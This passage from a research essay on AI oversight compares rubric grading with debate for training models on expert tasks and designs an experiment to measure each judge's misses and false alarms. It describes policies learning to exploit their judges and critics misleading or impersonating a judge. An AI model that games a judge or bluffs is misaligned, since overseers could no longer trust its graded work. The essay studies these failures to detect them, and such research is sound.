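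The invented judges above suggest how this is possible. The judge that the critic fooled passes 20% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.17. The judge that the solver fooled passes 99% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, so J is 0.09. The first judge gives low scores, but the solver can still learn from it because J is positive.

This fails if the critic's false objections work especially well against one kind of right answer. For example, the mistaken objection about pupils' earlier marks would work against every sound plan that compares the two groups directly, so the solver would learn to avoid such plans.

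Differences in design may explain why the judge held up better in Kenton and colleagues' study. Their problems were hard enough that the solver often failed. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the limit was meant to leave room for improvement. If a solver is wrong on 30% of problems, a critic can win 30% of debates honestly. If the solver is wrong on only 5%, the critic can win more than 5% only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues also used larger models and strict word limits, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered most.

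### Does the critic need training at all?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), a LessWrong post, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether a better-optimised critic makes the solver more accurate. They imitated training by selecting from many samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker judge estimated the chance that the solution was right.

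Best-of-10 selection draws ten solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one the judge rates highest. With 50 solutions, this raises the top-rated solution's chance of being chosen from 2% to about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Gould and colleagues optimised the critic in the same way, keeping the critique that most lowered the judge's rating.

Without critiques, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs. Adding a critique corrected this, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no difference. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on proofs. A follow-up comment reports that averaging the judge's ratings over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while searching for the most damaging critique had little effect except on programming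 problems with rebuttals.

A critique can convince the judge even when its calculation is wrong. One programming problem asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The program used a wrong formula, which gives 6 for a centre with two tips. One critic also calculated 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic calculated 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct value is 5. The first step reaches one tip. Each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes an average of four more steps. The second critic was right that the formula fails, but the judge accepted a wrong calculation as proof. The same judge might accept an equally wrong calculation against a correct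 program.

The result on optimising the critic seems to conflict with the findings of Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the baseline. They conclude that the critic must learn alongside the solver. One explanation for the difference is that selection works on each question separately, so it can't reproduce a trick that carries over from one question to the next, such as impersonating the judge. A solver in training can also learn what a frozen critic tends to miss, as the policy did when Wu and colleagues froze the critic in *RLAC*.

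Neither study settles whether training the critic helps. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their frozen critics. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covers only 28 questions, with the debaters' reasoning switched off, and the post says that optimising the critic might help on harder questions or under stronger optimisation. A developer could reasonably start with an untrained critic, which is cheaper and hasn't been trained in ways that could teach it to fool the judge, and train it only if it starts to miss the solver's wrong answers.

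Another option is to change the critic's reward. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that having debaters compete can work less well than having them cooperate, and that small errors by the judge can cause disproportionate losses in accuracy. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critic for naming a real weakness that the policy then fixes. This gives the critic less reason to bluff, but a judge must still decide whether the weakness was real and whether the revision improved the answer.

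### What debate training costs

Debate training requires more text and more votes than the baseline. Suppose the solver learns from 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution gets eight votes. The baseline then needs 128 votes per problem. Debate adds a critique of each solution. To train the critic as well, the method of Kenton and colleagues samples several critiques of a single solution. In this example, that adds one more solution, 16 more critiques and another 128 votes.

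| | Solutions | Critiques | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 | 0 | 128 |
| Debate | 17 | 32 | 256 |

The critiques are short, but the model also reasons before writing each one. Debate also needs more training steps to reach its peak, partly because of the lower learning rate. In the selection experiments, with 20 rebuttals to every critique, Arcadia Alignment needed about 52,500 model calls per question, at a cost of roughly $500.

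Tuning adds work that is harder to estimate. A developer has to find a word limit and a learning rate at which neither player overwhelms the judge, and Kenton and colleagues could recognise a good setting because they had the correct answers. Using one model for both roles saves memory, but the roles may interfere with each other. The developer also ends up with a model that has been trained to bluff, even if it is never used for critiques again. It is unknown whether this affects its behaviour on other tasks.

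If a developer can afford to have experts mark a sample of answers throughout training, stopping the baseline's training when its accuracy peaks may be the better choice. In this experiment, that would have given up only about 2 points of accuracy. Debate is more attractive when nobody can supply those marks, but Kenton and colleagues haven't tested it on such tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest doing so with a more powerful model in place of the correct answers. That model could also fail to detect the hacking, since policies trained against one judge have learned to fool stronger models that weren't used in their training.

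## How rubrics and debate could be compared directly on expert tasks

No published experiment seems to have compared rubric grading with debate on the same open-ended expert work. The evidence on rubrics comes mostly from medicine, law, finance and research reports, while the evidence on debate comes mostly from mathematics, code, puzzles and stories that the judge couldn't read. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of safeguards for AI agents, says it is too early to rank debate even against two other oversight methods, neither of which is rubric grading.

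The two main debate papers of 2026 leave the question open. Elasky and colleagues used code and puzzles, and describe transfer to tasks that no program can grade as a hypothesis for further work. Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics. They list open-ended research and summarising long documents among the tasks that most need debate, but tested neither.

### The nearest comparisons

The closest study, by Farrow and colleagues, did not include debate. It used 380 pairs of medical answers, each made up of an original and a copy with a planted error. GPT-4.1 had given both answers in each pair the same score using a HealthBench rubric. It then split each answer into about 32 claims, searched the web for each one and decided whether the results supported it. The planted error appeared as a claim in 88.7% of pairs, and GPT-4.1 flagged 87.5% of those claims, so it caught about 78% of the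 errors it had missed with the rubric.

However, the judge also flagged 55.3% of the same passages before the errors were added, so the errors raised the flag rate by only about 22 percentage points. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those earlier flags may have been correct. The test used only pairs on which the rubric had failed, so it can't show which errors a rubric catches and a search misses. It also left out omissions, which give a search nothing to check.

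Farrow and colleagues also tried naming each type of error in the rubric. With a criterion against fabricated evidence, GPT-4.1 flagged 90.6% of the answers that cited an invented study. But when the researchers replaced the invented studies with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 labeled 29 of 30 as fabricated, sometimes because it treated their publication dates as being in the future. The criterion was sound, but the judge couldn't apply it without looking up the studies.

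Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, made seven copies of an earthquake data analysis and planted a different error in each. Seven models graded each copy three times against a 26-item rubric for a university assignment.

| Planted error | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Random numbers presented as downloaded data | 14% |
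| An adjustment the paper describes is missing from the model | 90% |
| The headline result is wrong | 92% |
| The tests check nothing | 92% |
| The paper names the wrong data source | 93% |
| The paper claims a causal effect but estimates an association | 93% |
| A reference to a table leads nowhere | 95% |

Only the invented data lowered the score much, because the rubric gives such work zero overall. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 85% to the copy with the false causal claim and 82% to the sound version.

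The graders may have noticed the other errors despite these marks. An average item is worth about 4% of the total, so a grader who noticed an error and gave no credit for that item would barely change the mark. In the main experiment, marks from the same grader for the same project also differed by almost 4 points on average. A fair comparison therefore requires asking the judge which error it found.

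### Would results from mathematics and code carry over?

The case for transfer is that checking work is often easier than producing it, in the professions as well as in mathematics. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VADE* that a professional analysis is hard to produce because someone has to find and interpret the evidence, but much easier to verify once the evidence is fixed. They had one model write a reference analysis from sources such as company filings. A second model then had to reach the same conclusions from the same evidence without seeing the first analysis. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 of the resulting tasks and found that 93.5% needed no substantive revision.

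That is encouraging for debate, since an opponent can show the judge the decisive evidence. But Chen and colleagues discarded candidate tasks whose sources didn't support a unique answer, so their result covers the more checkable part of finance. The tutoring plan also shows that a judge can have all the evidence and still not know what to conclude from it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue against relying on transfer. A developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design experiments that reveal dishonesty. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the training will have the same flaw. The developer can't check whether the skill transferred without a reliable way to grade the new experiments, which the developer lacked in the first place. They also warn against treating models' good writing as evidence that transfer works, because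 people can judge writing and so can train models on it directly.

Debates about research may also end differently from debates about programs, where an objection can end with an input on which the program fails. A dispute about a research finding may end with a question on which experts may disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without supporting evidence. A panel of those physicists would probably have ruled for the debater who argued that the aether existed.

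The benefits of a critic seem likely to carry over to mistakes that someone can demonstrate to a layperson, such as the adjustment for hours of study. There is much less reason to expect them where the last step is an expert judgement. An experiment should include both kinds of mistake and report the results separately.

### Sandwiching

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight on tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert can't. This follows sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed in 2022 with experiments on question answering. In sandwiching, the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains, the non-experts supervise the model with the help of an oversight method. The experts take no part in the supervision and supply the standard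 for measuring the result.

The benefit of a method is the share of the gap between the two groups that it closes. With J, the pass rate of right answers minus that of wrong ones, this is:

share of gap closed = (J with help − J without help) ÷ (experts' J − J without help)

If non-experts have a J of 0.2 alone and 0.5 with help, and experts have 0.8, the method closes half of the gap.

Giving people more help doesn't always make their judgments more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two later studies in which people with structured assistance did no better overall than people who simply consulted the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten forms of assistance for people checking facts in AI-written sentences. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, people without help were right 71.3% of the time, while the AI was right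 60.5% of the time. Showing people the AI's search results and quotations helped them without making them rely on the AI too much, but adding its verdict and confidence led them to follow it when it was wrong. As participants gained practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, so an experiment with human judges should compare people with the same amount of practice.

### Building the test set

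The comparison could use plans for evaluating social programmes, such as the tutoring plan. One group of experts writes a rubric for each task before any answers exist. A second group writes sound answers and makes a copy of each with one planted error. This group doesn't see the rubrics, so they can't influence which errors it plants. A third expert then sorts the errors by whether the rubric covers them.

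| Kind of error | What the rubric contains | What the plan does |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied criterion | "Makes a sound adjustment" | Adjusts for hours of study |
| Uncovered error | Nothing about pupils who drop out | Leaves out pupils who quit the programme, so mostly keen ones remain in the tutored group |
| Wrong criterion | "Adjusts for hours of study" | Adjusts for hours of study |

Errors that a rubric doesn't cover should be easy to collect. When Farrow and colleagues had models match planted errors to the question-specific criteria in HealthBench, 66% of the altered answers had no relevant criterion. The share was 24% for answers that wrongly played down an urgent problem, 88% for those that gave a wrong numerical threshold, and 95% for those that cited invented evidence.

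Wrong criteria may be too rare in real rubrics to study, so the organisers would have to insert some. They should report the results for these cases separately, because wrong criteria would be far more common in the experiment than in real rubrics.

Experts must also check the planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) manually audited 40 errors planted in research papers and found that 33 were valid, 2 weren't errors and 5 were ambiguous. Experts must check the sound answers too, or the organisers won't know whether an apparent false alarm is in fact a real error. Two experts should judge every answer independently, and the organisers should drop any answer on which the experts disagree. That could be a substantial share, since physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Dropping these answers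 makes the remaining labels more reliable but excludes the most contestable work.

### Five arms with the same budget

The same weak judge grades every answer in each of five ways.

| Arm | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Rubric | The fixed criteria |
| Rubric with tools | The criteria, web search and a code interpreter |
| Rubric with one critic | The criteria and one critique by a stronger model |
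| Claim checking | The answer's claims and search results for each one |
| Debate | An exchange between a defender and an opponent, both stronger models |

The judge should also grade the answers with no help, to set the lower end of the gap. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which compared ways to judge research agents, found that rubrics were most useful to judges strong enough to apply them reliably, so a strong judge would bias the comparison toward rubrics.

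The critic and the debaters must not know which answers contain planted errors, and the opponent must attack the sound answers too. The organisers should record the critic's own verdicts to see whether the judge adds anything to them. They should also record the judge's verdict after the opponent's first message. Debate differs from the critic arm because it includes replies and has no rubric, and comparing this early verdict with the final one shows how much the replies contribute.

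Equal computation means spending the same amount per answer in every arm. The costs reported by Elasky and colleagues and by Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that a full debate can cost hundreds of times as much as grading one answer with a rubric. The rubric arm could use the difference for longer reasoning or repeated grading, although repeated grading averages out only random errors. Running every arm at several budgets would show where extra spending stops helping.

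The comparison needs to count expert time separately, because only three of the five arms use an expert's rubric. However, one rubric can be used to grade thousands of answers to the same task during training.

### Counting misses and false alarms

For each answer, the judge decides whether it contains an error serious enough for an expert to reject it and, if so, names the error. The organisers should count both the flawed answers the judge accepts and the sound answers it rejects. They can combine these into Youden's J, which is the share of flawed answers caught minus the share of sound answers rejected. If the judge in one arm misses 30% of flawed answers and rejects 30% of sound ones, that arm has a J of 0.4. An arm where the judge misses 40% and rejects 5% has a J of 0.55, and would give the better training signal if the judge's mistakes were random.

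Rubric scores need a cut-off to become verdicts. The organisers can use a separate set of answers to tune every arm to reject the same share of sound answers, say 10%, then compare how many errors each arm misses.

A rejection should count as a catch only if the judge names the right error. *ProReviewer* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on papers with planted errors, warns against crediting comments that are merely related to the error. For example, if the planted error is an unsupported claim that findings apply elsewhere, a general request to discuss whether they do can look like a catch. Similarly, "the plan should say more about confounding" doesn't identify the adjustment for hours of study. An expert who doesn't know which arm produced a comment should decide the doubtful cases.

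### How many errors the experiment needs

Suppose the rubric misses 40% of planted errors and debate misses 30%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

errors per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)²

This gives 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 350 errors per arm. Telling 40% from 20% would take about 80 per arm, and telling it from 35% would take nearly 1,500.

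A model can grade the same 350 flawed answers in every arm because it keeps no memory between arms. Human judges should see each task only once, so five arms would require 1,750 judgements of flawed answers and another 1,750 of sound ones.

Comparing each of the four alternatives with the rubric creates four opportunities for a difference to appear by chance. Dividing the 5% false-positive rate among the four comparisons raises the requirement to about 500 errors per arm. Detecting a 10-point difference within each of the three kinds of error takes 350 errors of each kind. The errors should also come from many different tasks, because several errors planted in one answer aren't independent observations.

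### Answers optimised against each arm

An arm that catches planted errors can still fail once a policy learns which errors the arm misses, as happened with the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against. The second round therefore trains five copies of one policy, each on the verdicts of a different arm and with the same amount of compute. In the critic and debate arms, the models that raise objections should also be trained.

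Experts then read answers from all five policies and the original, without seeing the rubrics or knowing which policy produced each answer. The main results are the share of answers the experts accept and the share of rejected answers that the training judge had passed. Comparing these shares at several points in training would show whether a policy is still improving or has begun to exploit its judge.

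This round is expensive. If two experts each read 350 answers from each of the five trained policies, at half an hour per answer, they will spend 1,750 hours in total. Results also vary between training runs, so the organisers should repeat each run. They could save money by dropping any arm that did little better than the unaided judge in the first round.

### Which results would favour which method

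| Result | Method it favours |
|---|---|
| The rubric misses few errors, and experts approve of the policy trained on it | Static rubric |
| Tools remove most of the rubric's misses without adding false alarms | Tools |
| One critique catches the uncovered errors, and replies add nothing | A single critic |
| Claim checking catches faulty inferences as well as false statements | Decomposition |
| Debate catches errors that one critique misses, and still does so after training | Debate |

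Reasoning errors that the rubric doesn't cover are the most informative. A static rubric can catch them only through a catch-all criterion, which a weak judge may be unable to apply. If the critic and the debaters can't expose them either, the case for adversarial oversight of expert work becomes much weaker. Cases where the rubric's criteria are wrong test whether a judge that hears a good objection will overrule the rubric. If no arm of the experiment closes much of the gap between the judge and the experts, the developer shouldn't train on this judge's verdicts.

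The two rounds could also favor different methods. If debate does better than rubrics on planted errors, but experts are less satisfied with the debate-trained policy's answers than with the rubric-trained policy's, debate would suit one-off evaluation better than training.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are convenient because, as Huang and colleagues note, researchers only have to confirm that a change introduced an error, without verifying the rest of the text. But a judge's catch rate on planted errors can greatly overstate how well it finds natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested safeguards on a system that answers questions by querying a database. The safeguards held back 70–90% of the planted errors that required a model's judgement to detect, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system had actually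 produced. They also held back between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so they hardly distinguished the natural errors from correct work.

One reason may be that a planted error contradicts the sound answer around it, while a model can build the rest of its answer on its own mistake. The answer's author matters too. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics favoured the original over the altered copy in 46.7% of pairs when a weak medical model had written the answer, but in 30.8% when OpenAI's o3 had. Differences in length explained only part of the gap. The test set should therefore include answers by strong models as well as by experts.

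The second round includes natural errors, but only those that its expert readers notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes unlike human ones, which experts may overlook and wouldn't think to plant. They suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. The organisers could ask the policy to plan or predict such work, have each arm judge the plan or prediction, and compare the verdicts with what the researchers found.
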